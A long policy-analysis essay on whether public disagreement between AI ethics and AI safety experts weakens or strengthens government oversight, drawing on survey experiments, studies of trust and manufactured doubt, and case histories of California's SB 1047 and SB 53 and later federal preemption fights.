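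Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that extinction talk could cause some distraction. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this does nothing about the danger they fear. One of the team, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer, but readers can check the team's reasoning for themselves. Its main weakness is that any one of the four effects could be enough to distract a government, so a critic doesn't need all of them. Their list of what politicians did about present harms also can't show how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Part of the list is out of date too, because Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on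 AI in January 2025.

An experiment can supply the missing comparison. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with preregistered hypotheses and a total of 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, recruited 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

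If extinction headlines distract people from present harms, those who read them should rate those harms lower than the control group does. For each question, the table shows the difference between the two groups' ratings in the first experiment that included it and in the June experiment, which repeated it.

| Rating of present harms | Scale | First experiment to ask | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
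| Whether AI could cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely they are within ten years | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How significant their impact would be | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six figures, the −0.42, is negative. It narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses at once (adjusted P = 0.051). Only the +0.18 was significant after that correction, and it suggests that extinction headlines made people slightly more worried about present harms. The distraction argument predicts a negative effect, so the −0.42 deserves more attention than the paper's title would suggest, but the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. A simple average of the two results is about a sixth of a point on a ten-point scale. The headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point out of five, but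 they still considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or misinformation, but weaker evidence about governments. A participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a legislative committee with ten days for hearings has to divide them between the two. Its members might sincerely rate both dangers as very serious and still give most of the days to one. Similarly, an agency that can afford twenty new staff has to decide whether they should know more about hacking or about employment discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes a similar distinction. It accepts that the results count against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

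A better test would track budgets and hearing time before and after extinction became a mainstream topic, and would identify where the money came from. A donor who gives to safety research because she fears extinction might never have given to a group that audits hiring software, so the ethics camp would have lost nothing. Public money is more likely to involve a trade-off. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis which found that funding for AI ethics organisations had continued and that public interest in AI ethics, judged by Google searches, had held steady or grown. This evidence is closer to what the test requires, but it covers only the first months after the extinction statement.

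Talk of extinction reached people who set policy agendas. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to *Nature*'s editors, notes that it was under discussion in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before the UK summit of November 2023. But some legislators reacted by defending the focus on near-term harms. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from problems such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, though it didn't rule out a catastrophe. The same paper complains that neither emphasis captures the harms AI does in poorer countries. The two camps may therefore be competing for attention that people in those countries need and rarely get.

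### What a public quarrel does to trust

Even if there is enough attention for everyone, officials may discount what experts tell them. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, warn that public quarrels could "poison the well" for everyone who works on AI policy. Policymakers might come to see the experts as interest groups rather than an epistemic community, and ask what they want instead of whether their claims are true. Stix and Maas also thought that AI policy was still flexible in 2021 but would become harder to change as the public and the companies settled on their views. They worried that experts who spent those years arguing might lose influence just as governments began to need them.

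When the paper came out, Stix had been coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI, so she knew how officials treat advisers, but the paper doesn't report how any official reacted to a dispute between the camps. Stix and Maas argue from the history of other technologies and admit that the field was too young for anyone to say what effect its divisions were having.

Experiments on other subjects show that expert dissent can reduce public support and trust. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, told survey respondents about different levels of scientific disagreement, and found that even a modest amount reduced their support for environmental policy. van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, tested whether the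 critic's expertise matters. They ran the same experiment on 105 psychology students, 110 people online and 105 members of the Australian public. Each participant read 16 news items of about 50 words, in which one scientist made a claim and another person, from either the same field or a different one, called the findings debatable. In all three groups, participants trusted the first scientist less when the critic was a specialist in the subject.

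Among the students this difference was 0.39 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a change of a word or two in a job description. The readers' reaction was sensible, since a specialist's objection is better evidence of a problem than an outsider's. The experiment can't show how much harm a quarrel does overall, because every item contained a critic. Its topics were also uncontroversial, such as how high a species of bird flies on moonlit nights. Few people have a political stake in such topics, and they weren't going to lead to legislation.

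If disagreement weakens support for policy, publicizing agreement might strengthen it. Climate researchers have tested this idea extensively. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) told some of its 10,527 participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Participants had underestimated that figure by 12 percentage points on average. The message raised their estimates by 0.47 standard deviations, but it shifted their own beliefs about the climate by no more than 0.10 and had no direct effect on their support for public action.

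*The Gateway Belief Model*, an experiment on 6,301 Americans, is more encouraging. It found that people who learn of a consensus change their attitudes, and that those changes predict more support for action. The two results can be reconciled. In the 27-country test, only about a fifth of the change in perceived agreement carried over into beliefs. If a fifth of the change in beliefs then carried over into support for action, support would move by 0.02 standard deviations, too little for even a very large experiment to detect reliably. Hearing about dissent may do more harm than hearing about agreement does good, but the studies differ in too many ways for a fair comparison.

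None of these experiments was about AI, and their participants were members of the public. Public opinion mostly affects power, because voters can make legislation easier or harder to pass. Judgement depends more on ministers and their staff, who can question an expert at length and ask what would change her mind. They may be better than the public at telling a serious objection from a feud, but they may also have made up their minds already and want only an expert who agrees with them. The Scholars Strategy Network, an American association of academics, says policymakers rarely know whether the experts they hear from speak for most of their profession, and that the result can be "our experts versus your experts".

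### Borrowed arguments and manufactured doubt

Opponents of a regulation can use disagreement among experts to argue against it. The Scholars Strategy Network says that false claims that scientists were divided over smoking and cancer delayed policy debates for decades. Ding, Maibach and colleagues (2011), in *Support for climate policy and societal action are linked to perceptions*, describe a similar campaign by organised opponents of American climate laws to convince the public that climate scientists disagreed widely. People who believed this were less likely to support climate policy. The survey can't show whether the belief or the opposition came first, because someone who already dislikes a carbon tax has a reason to believe that the science is unsettled.

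Leading AI researchers disagree in public about whether the technology could kill everyone, so an opponent of regulation only has to choose whom to quote. Tobacco companies had to invent a dispute or exaggerate a tiny one. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, said that present problems with AI deserved full attention and that he doubted many of the futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, objected to the UK summit's emphasis on existential threats. Both were making much the same argument as Gebru, who wants far stricter control of companies like theirs. They may well have believed it, and an executive repeating it doesn't make it false. But a minister who hears it from both Gebru and Clegg could easily conclude that catastrophic risk needs no new law, without noticing that only Gebru is asking for a law on AI's other risks.

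Companies can just as easily use the safety camp's arguments for their own benefit. Critics say executives who talk about extinction make themselves look responsible and their products look powerful. Swoboda and colleagues reply that this would be a risky strategy for a company, since frightened politicians tend to regulate more. The risk depends on the rules that follow, because a company might accept a licence it can easily afford if the same licence keeps out smaller rivals.

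The fullest study of corporate influence on AI rules offers little evidence that companies exploit splits among experts. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 ways in which companies bend regulation in their favour, including lobbying, private meetings, paying for research, playing down risks and promoting studies that lack scientific rigour. It identifies 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common types involved shaping public debate and evading existing law.

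The researchers also grouped the arguments that accompanied these tactics into 11 recurring themes. The most frequent was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15%. Others appealed to national interest or competitiveness. None of the themes was that experts disagree; the closest was the claim that lawmakers don't understand the technology, which was uncommon.

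These counts are rough. Two people read each article separately and then settled their differences by discussion. Before that discussion, they had chosen exactly the same tactics for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. Three-quarters of the articles were Reuters reports from around the international AI summits, which wouldn't cover a lobbyist quoting one professor against another in a senator's office. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure whether any tactic changed a law. Still, if companies were relying heavily on expert disagreement, one would expect some trace of it in 100 articles. Perhaps they don't need it, because the argument that regulation will eliminate jobs and help China works whether or not the experts are united.

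Companies can also influence which disagreements people hear about and which critics get a platform. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of AI coverage in the *New York Times* in which 67% of the quotations came from representatives of commercial technology companies and 6% from civil society. The analysis found that reporters described industry representatives as experts and industry critics as sceptics. The industry also sponsors the ethics camp's conferences, FAccT and AIES. None of this proves that anyone changed a finding for money.

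Telling readers who pays an expert may not help them much. In half of the news items that van Antwerpen and colleagues wrote, the critic had a vested interest, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills. The items mentioned this subtly, as real newspapers often do. The students gave it some weight, but the other two groups largely ignored it. If readers of AI news are similar, a company can have its own scientist dispute a finding and lose little by disclosing the connection.

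### What unanimity can hide

These are all reasons for experts to settle their differences privately and speak with one voice. In May 2023 many people thought they had. Less than two weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement about extinction, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed ways to govern AI worldwide. He said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, and "we must take those warnings seriously".

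Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable* that Guterres treated the statement as the uniform assessment of experts, when they were deeply divided. Most obviously, they disagreed about whether artificial general intelligence would be a disaster or a blessing. Less visibly, they disagreed about whether anyone was about to build it, or whether it would transform society if they did. Fisher and Severini call people who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and contrast them with a looser group of skeptics. Skeptics can't sign a statement about the dangers of superintelligence without seeming to accept that it is coming, so a debate about whether it will be good or bad excludes them from the start.

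In this account, the two camps differ over three questions that knowledge of today's AI can't settle. Can anything other than a living brain be intelligent, and how would we know? How far ahead can we reasonably predict technology? And will innovation keep accelerating, or will new obstacles appear as fast as people overcome the old ones? Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has predicted runaway progress for decades, thinks successive technologies together produce endless exponential growth. His critic Theodore Modis fits curves to much of the same history and concludes that growth eventually levels off. Fisher and Severini think governments should put such questions to historians, philosophers and political theorists as well as computer scientists.

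They also think that false unanimity is harmful. If governments and companies believe that transformative AI is inevitable, each has a reason to build it first, and their race may be what brings it about. An official who knew that experts were divided could more easily ask whether the race was necessary.

Guterres may still have been right to act. A government can take a danger seriously without unanimous advice, just as Ruth's minister can order a delay even if Tom doesn't share her fears. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%, which many people would consider enough reason for precautions. His mistake was to describe the experts as all agreeing. This would matter most later, when a government that believed him had to explain why so many of them opposed its bill.

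Old dissent can also mislead. Fisher and Severini review several skeptical arguments, including the economist Daron Acemoglu's suggestion that models which learn from human behaviour won't do better than humans. That view was respectable in 2024 but is much harder to defend at the end of 2026. An adviser who still presented it as one side of an even debate would be hiding how much weaker the case for it has become.

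A joint list of priorities can hide as much disagreement as a joint warning. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three areas, out of 24, where they were most concerned about AI causing harm by 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of the experts chose them. Concentration of power came next, with 23.5%, then disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality, and dangerous capabilities, each with about 22%. If the experts had chosen at random, each area would have received 12.5%, about half the top area's share. It would be accurate to call those five "the experts' top concerns", even though roughly three-quarters of the experts left each one off their own lists.

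When experts are united, politicians can use their advice to avoid responsibility for political decisions. In *Following the science?*, a set of interviews with government advisers in five European countries during the Covid-19 pandemic, some advisers complained that ministers had presented political decisions as if they followed from science alone. One Dutch adviser disliked hearing the prime minister say he simply did what the advisory board told him. Scientists could estimate how many infections closing a school would prevent, but they had no special authority to say whether that was worth the lost schooling.

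*Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* argues that politicians who do this make the same mistake as people who deny the science, because both ignore uncertainty and legitimate disagreement. The paper recommends that expert committees publish minority reports, like the dissenting opinions of US Supreme Court judges. Advice on what to do always contains some judgement about what matters, so it can't be both useful and perfectly neutral, but a published dissent at least lets outsiders distinguish the facts from the value judgements.

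The philosopher Stephen John worries that openness from scientists can backfire when the public has a false picture of science. People who think scientists always agree about sound findings will take any disagreement as a sign that a finding is unsound, and those who profit from doubt can exploit this. *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* calls the worry legitimate but argues that experts should still disclose their doubts and values. It cites research suggesting that ordinary people can understand uncertainty when someone explains it well. John's point is strongest where a consensus is solid and its opponents are paid to attack it, as with tobacco. It is weaker for AI, because an expert who kept quiet about the disagreement would give a false picture of what is known.

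Dissent also helps catch mistakes. When OpenAI proposed a ceiling based on perplexity, Kaplan publicly pointed out its flaws four days later. Regulators who had heard only from OpenAI might have written the measure into law. The benefit depends on critics noticing different things. If each reviewer misses a particular flaw in a safety test 30% of the time, two independent reviewers both miss it 9% of the time, but two who trained together and share every blind spot both miss it 30% of the time. This is a practical reason to worry that the research communities are insular, and to want an ethics researcher and a safety researcher to read the same report.

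Adding a second reviewer also produces more false objections, however. If each reviewer wrongly objects to a sound test 20% of the time, and they err independently, a sound test will draw at least one objection 36% of the time. Without capable staff to investigate the objections and dismiss the bad ones, a government will see only that the experts disagree again.

### How to tell harmful division from useful division

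Whether division helps or harms oversight probably depends more on what officials do after a dispute than on how loudly experts argue. In principle, we can observe what they do and compare it with the table, which lists what we would expect to see if division harms oversight (middle column) or helps it (right-hand column).

| Part of oversight | If division does harm | If division helps |
|---|---|---|
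| Information | Reporting rules stall over whose harms count, or cover one camp's concerns while money for the other's falls | Each camp finds gaps in what companies disclose, and the rules grow to cover both kinds of harm |
| Judgement | Officials cite disagreement as a reason to wait, or pick advisers by their conclusions | Officials ask what the dispute turns on, order a test and change their advice when the result comes in |
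| Power | Opponents quote one camp against the other, and legislators drop the provision in question | Legislators repair the provision that experts criticised, and a regulator later enforces it |

Information should be the easiest to check, because reporting forms and agency budgets are often public. If the distraction argument is right, spending on discrimination or labour harms will fall, or grow more slowly than it otherwise would have, when spending on catastrophic risk rises. If both rise together, faster than spending on comparable technologies, that would count against the argument. The test needs figures from several countries, since a single government may cut a budget for reasons unrelated to AI.

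Researchers can look for effects on judgement in committee reports and in the reasons officials give for their decisions. Stix and Maas's fear would come true if officials began to describe advice by the camp it came from and stopped discussing the evidence. Researchers could also run an experiment in which they give legislative staff the same finding about an AI model with unanimous support, with a reasoned dissent, or with a dissent that only attacks the other side's motives. If only the personal attack did damage, experts could keep disagreeing and would need to change only how they do it.

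The role of opponents' power is the hardest part to assess, because a bill that divides experts usually has rich opponents too. A lobbyist quoting a professor is weak evidence that expert disagreement mattered, since the lobbyist would otherwise have found another argument. Better evidence would come from pairs of similar provisions that faced the same lobby, where experts had split over one and supported the other. If the disputed and supported provisions failed at about the same rate, lobbying would be a more likely cause than expert disagreement.

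## What expert splits did in fights over AI laws

Two Californian bills allow a rough comparison. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both to address catastrophes that frontier models might cause, and both went to Governor Gavin Newsom over opposition from the technology lobby. Leading AI scientists took opposite sides over SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, after a working group co-led by a prominent opponent of the first bill had drawn up principles for regulating frontier AI. Agreement among experts may have helped SB 53, but the bill also demanded much less of the companies, which could also explain why it succeeded.

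### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024), developers of these models would have had to publish and follow safety protocols, hire outside auditors every year, and build in a way to shut down any model still under their control. They would also have had to take "reasonable care" not to cause or enable a catastrophe.

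A developer would have had to pay for a disaster only if four conditions held, which Russell, Yu and colleagues (2024) list in *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*:

- The model caused or materially enabled mass casualties or $500 million in damage, for example through a biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure.
- Training it cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which was more than any model had used at the time.
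- A search engine, a weak AI model or public information would not have served the culprit just as well.
- The developer failed to take reasonable care.

Under the bill, a developer that had properly tested such a model and added sensible safeguards would have owed nothing, even if criminals had used the model to knock out a power grid and done $600 million of damage. Kohler and Klaus point out that negligence law already required reasonable care. The bill's main additions were to spell out what that care involved and to let the state sue a company that refused to test.

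### Scientists on both sides

On 6 August 2024, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li attacked the bill in Fortune. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*, Li (2024) was especially worried about smaller developers. A day later, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell supported the bill in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). They called it the "bare minimum" and noted that it required no licence and let companies assess their own risks. The following week, Bengio (2024) replied to Li in Fortune, saying he had enormous respect for her science but disagreed with her about the bill.

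Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun joined Li in opposing the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that they and other opponents thought its language was too vague. Faculty, postdoctoral researchers and students at several University of California campuses signed a statement of opposition, according to CalChamber (2024), the newsletter of the state's chamber of commerce. Employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, writing that it was "feasible and appropriate" for the companies to test for severe harms. OpenAI opposed it, according to Axios in *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

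The fight over the bill mostly set people worried about catastrophe against people worried about open models and small companies, rather than ethics researchers against safety researchers. Supporters did not need to agree about the danger. In a letter, Russell, Yu and colleagues wrote that they had "differing views about the bill and the risks" but still wanted Newsom to sign it. Gary Marcus, who doubts the industry's claims for its models, signed the letter alongside Hinton.

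The ethics camp featured in the debate mainly because others cited its work. On 19 August two Californian members of Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, urged the speaker of the State Assembly to stop the bill. They pointed to "significant disagreement within the AI safety field" over scope and definitions, and concluded that there was no evidentiary basis for such a restrictive law (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). As evidence of this disagreement, they cited a 2020 paper co-written by Deborah Raji. They also cited Emily Bender's 2023 testimony to Congress, which they said contradicted many of the bill's assumptions, though both sources predate the bill.

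This letter is the best evidence that the split did political damage, because two legislators gave it in writing as a reason to oppose the bill. But Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that the bill would drive open development out of California and entrench big companies, and that the federal government should handle national security. They had misgivings about "speculative" misuse as well, and would probably have opposed the bill even if every AI scientist had used the same definitions. The letter didn't persuade the legislature, which passed the bill before the end of the month.

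### Why Newsom vetoed it

The decision was Newsom's, and he gave different reasons for his veto. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to regulating models by their size. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it wasn't based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI capabilities. He agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

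Newsom didn't mention the disagreement among scientists. His complaint about size was nearly the opposite of Li's, since she feared for small developers and he thought small models might need oversight too. The split may have helped his call for better evidence, which resembles Lofgren and Eshoo's argument and would have been harder for him to make if Li, Ng and LeCun had sided with Bengio and Hinton.

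Lobbying is the best alternative to expert dissent as an explanation for the veto. The bill's opponents included much of Big Tech, many venture capitalists and the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and some warned that companies would leave California. Newsom pointed out early in his veto message that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Li had also founded a start-up with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's fiercest opponents. That backing makes it harder to treat lobbying and expert dissent as separate causes, though it doesn't make her argument wrong.

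Electoral interest explains less. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi sided with Li. Fortune (2024) cited a report that Wiener was interested in Pelosi's seat in Congress and might one day run against her daughter for it. Pelosi told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that her opposition had nothing to do with elections. Even if elections had motivated her, Newsom would still have needed his own reason.

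Kohler and Klaus blame some of the hostility on poor drafting. The first version of Wiener's bill exposed developers to prosecution for perjury and used unfamiliar legal language that might have had large effects on open models. Wiener amended the bill heavily before it passed, so the drafting explains the bitterness of the fight better than it explains the veto.

### The working group and SB 53

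After demanding evidence, Newsom asked Li, the bill's best-known scientific critic, to lead a study with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Raji was in the writing group, and Bengio and Arvind Narayanan reviewed the draft, which reduced the risk that choosing a critic of the bill would produce a convenient answer. Reviewers don't necessarily endorse the result, but they can raise objections before publication.

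Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that California would need rules even though experts disagree about the probability of severe harms, and they didn't try to settle that disagreement. They counted modelling, simulations and the history of other technologies as evidence, along with harms already observed. This approach let someone with Bengio's fears and someone with Narayanan's doubts support the same measures, especially those that would produce more evidence. They recommended that companies disclose more about their models, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and that the state collect reports of incidents.

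Bommasani and colleagues also took no position on any bill and left out AI's effects on jobs, the environmental impact of data centres and many kinds of misuse. They said this followed from Newsom's request. The narrow scope also let them agree without resolving the questions that matter most to many populists and ethics researchers.

SB 53 turned part of this advice into law. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, and companies and the public can report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law protects employees who disclose serious dangers, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that break it (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). It took effect in January 2026.

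| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audits | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut down a model | Yes | No |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | Yes, without reasonable care | No new liability |
| Penalties for breaking the rules | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 gave California more information, but it left out the outside judgement of audits and much of the power in SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended independent evaluation, so experts' agreement on a measure wasn't enough to get it into the law. Amodei later said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 and that other participants had prevented it.

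Newsom gave regulation by size as one reason for his veto, but he later signed SB 53, whose heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models pass the same 10^26 threshold. This casts doubt on the reasons he gave. Bommasani and colleagues, who called thresholds imperfect but necessary tools, may have changed his mind, or size may never have been his main objection.

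Wiener and Newsom both credited the working group, and its three leaders welcomed SB 53 as a step towards their principle of "trust but verify". Politicians often say that their laws follow expert advice, so the credit doesn't prove much by itself. The bill's success despite industry opposition is stronger evidence of the group's influence. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that large technology companies spent millions on a last-minute campaign against it. If lobbying had been enough to kill SB 1047, we might have expected it to kill SB 53 too.

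But the industry lobby had also split over SB 53. Anthropic became the first major developer to endorse the bill, and Meta called it a positive step, as KQED reported in *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other business groups still opposed it. The weaker text, without audits or new liability, gave companies less reason to fight the bill, which could explain both their divided response and Newsom's signature.

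National politics had also changed. By September 2025 a Democratic governor could present an AI law as a response to Donald Trump, and Newsom's office did so, complaining that the federal government had failed to act. Expert opinion, the bill's contents and national politics all changed within a year, so nobody can say how much each contributed to Newsom's decision to sign. The working group likely helped, if only by giving him a respectable way to sign a bill from a senator whose previous bill he had rejected.

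### The ban on state laws

In 2025 Congress came close to making this work pointless with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which was part of Trump's budget bill. The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The California Governor's Office warned in *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025) that it would wipe out California's bans on AI-generated child pornography and on robocall scams against the elderly. The warning came from a political rival of Trump, but the moratorium would certainly have made a law like SB 53 hard to enforce. A later Senate version tied the moratorium to federal broadband funding.

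Safety and ethics researchers both had reason to oppose the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, since states were then passing most American rules on both catastrophic and everyday harms. Its public opponents also included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Steve Bannon, trade unions, child-safety campaigners, 40 state attorneys general from both parties, and 17 Republican governors. Its supporters included technology investors and companies that feared having to follow fifty sets of rules.

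On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee who had tried to negotiate a compromise, led the effort. She argued that states shouldn't lose their protections for children and artists before Congress had passed its own. Senators were less united than the margin suggests, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost.

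The moratorium's defeat is only weak evidence that experts are more effective when united. Senators had strong reasons to side with governors and parents whatever they thought about superintelligence, and the moratorium would probably have failed even if AI researchers had stayed silent. The vote does show that people with very little in common can defend existing oversight, since they only have to agree on what to reject.

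### Bargaining over preemption in 2026

A federal law that gave each member something it wanted could break up such an alliance, and the alliance's opponents soon tried to write one. Trump told his advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks to recommend legislation that would override state AI laws. The White House published the resulting framework on 20 March 2026, urging Congress to adopt "a minimally burdensome national standard". The framework supported age verification for children and left most of the details open.

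Mitchell (2026), in *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations*, described the competition to fill in those details:

| Group | Aim | Announced money |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance for a Better Future | Strong protections for children | At least $10 million |
| Leading the Future and its advocacy arm, Build American AI | A national framework with few restrictions | $100 million |
| Innovation Council Action, backed by Sacks | Opposing AI regulation | $100 million |

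The alliance held 15 meetings in Congress within two weeks of its launch. Its chief executive, Janet Vestal Kelly, conceded that technology companies had more lobbyists but said "we have leverage". One poll found that more than 80% of likely voters supported government guardrails on AI. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, called child protections "smart politics" and said they were the only way to get the child-safety groups to support preemption.

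If Leamer was right, Congress could win the support of child-safety groups without doing anything for people worried about biased hiring software or loss of control. A state could lose its power to regulate frontier models in exchange for age checks on websites. The experts' unity wouldn't help them much, because they couldn't deliver the votes that parents' groups could. Mitchell wrote for the Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, and interviewed conservatives and industry advocates, so researchers may have had more influence than her account suggests.

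The framework had still not become law in October, when the next dispute over preemption began. Disagreement among experts is hard to blame for the delay, since the advocates with the money and the voters disagreed too. Anyone who thought the framework would weaken oversight had reason to welcome the deadlock.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked, and this time safety advocates argued with one another over it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, described it as a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure passing it was better than passing nothing.

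Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate who scrutinises AI companies, included the draft in a list of complaints about Anthropic. He acknowledged that it contained good provisions, but he thought some of its language was meant to stop states from blocking dangerous deployments, and that the draft set an "enormously high bar" for the federal government to block them.

In a long reply, Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, but he defended the company's overall record, including its support for SB 53 when regulation was unpopular. He thought Anthropic's sacrifices for safety in the past year outnumbered the faults Calvin had found.

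Both men want governments to regulate frontier AI, so they disagreed partly about how much to give up for a federal law. An advocate who expects states to keep passing laws like SB 53 loses a lot from preemption. One who thinks only the federal government could stop a dangerous model might give up state powers for a federal regulator, if that regulator could act. Trust in Anthropic also mattered. If the company is trying to protect the public, its concessions to industry look like bargaining, but a company trying to protect itself would also prefer one set of rules to fifty.

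Congress hadn't enacted the draft, so the dispute can't explain how a law turned out, but it may have affected what Anthropic asked for. In November Amodei called for a federal minimum that states could exceed in most areas, which would meet much of Calvin's objection. But Amodei may already have held that view, and one public argument followed by one essay is weak evidence of influence. If criticism from allies did improve the proposal, this would be a small example of disagreement among experts helping oversight.

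### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had meanwhile introduced a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November 2026 article in the magazine Reason. The main complaint about the bill's drafting, reflected in the article's headline, is that the list of precursors would include systems already in use.

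The bill is close to what Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI have long wanted. Amodei wants to slow frontier development without halting it, while Narayanan and his colleagues would rather make society resilient than forbid a technology. Experts therefore disagree about the aim as well as the details.

By early December 2026 the bill had not become law. Sanders was still calling for a ban, but Casar had begun to promote a narrower measure for the next Congress, a ban on AI that builds better AI, which is closer to the speed limit that Amodei wants. The bill's failure to pass and Casar's shift are weak evidence about expert influence, because the sponsors were in the minority in both chambers and introduced the bill a few months before the Congress ended. Almost any ambitious bill would have stalled under those conditions, even if experts had united behind it.

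### Measuring coalitions from what people say

Case histories depend on whom the writer chooses to quote. Discourse networks are an attempt to be more systematic. To build one, researchers collect debates, articles and official submissions, and record who made each relevant statement and what it was about. They then link each speaker to the subjects they raised, with thicker links for subjects they raised more often.

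Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024), in *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem*, analysed Germany's AI policy debate as a network between 2017 and 2019, around the adoption of the national AI strategy. They coded 6,421 statements: 3,762 from a government consultation, 2,081 from parliament and 578 from two newspapers. For each statement, they recorded the speaker, the organisation and its type, the date, and the policy issue, such as health or civil rights. They counted a speaker's repeated mentions of an issue in one document only once. For parliament and the newspapers, they also adjusted for how active each participant was, so that a minister whom journalists often quoted, for example, wouldn't dominate the network.

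To find coalitions, researchers have to code the positions people take as well as the subjects they discuss, because a trade union and an employer might both talk constantly about jobs but want opposite laws. Here is how three participants in the SB 1047 debate would be coded on three claims, judging by their letters and the veto message.

| Claim | Bengio | Lofgren and Eshoo | Newsom |
|---|---|---|---|
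| California should make its own rules for frontier AI | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| There was enough evidence to pass SB 1047 | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| AI employees who report dangers need protection | Agree | Agree | No statement |

A simple score for two participants is the number of claims on which they agree minus the number on which they disagree. Bengio scores −1 with Lofgren and Eshoo, from one agreement and two disagreements. Newsom scores zero with both sides, so he sits exactly in the middle of the network even though he vetoed the bill. Adding a claim about whether to regulate models by size would move him away from Bengio, who considered it a merit that the bill covered only the largest models. The coalitions in such a network depend partly on which claims researchers choose to code.

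Lemke and colleagues found a scattered debate in Germany. The health ministry discussed AI only in connection with health, and the transport ministry only in connection with transport. The Greens raised the environment, and the far-right AfD raised crime. In the consultation, scientists, companies and business associations all concentrated on technology and the economy. Citizens' groups mostly stressed other subjects rather than opposing them directly.

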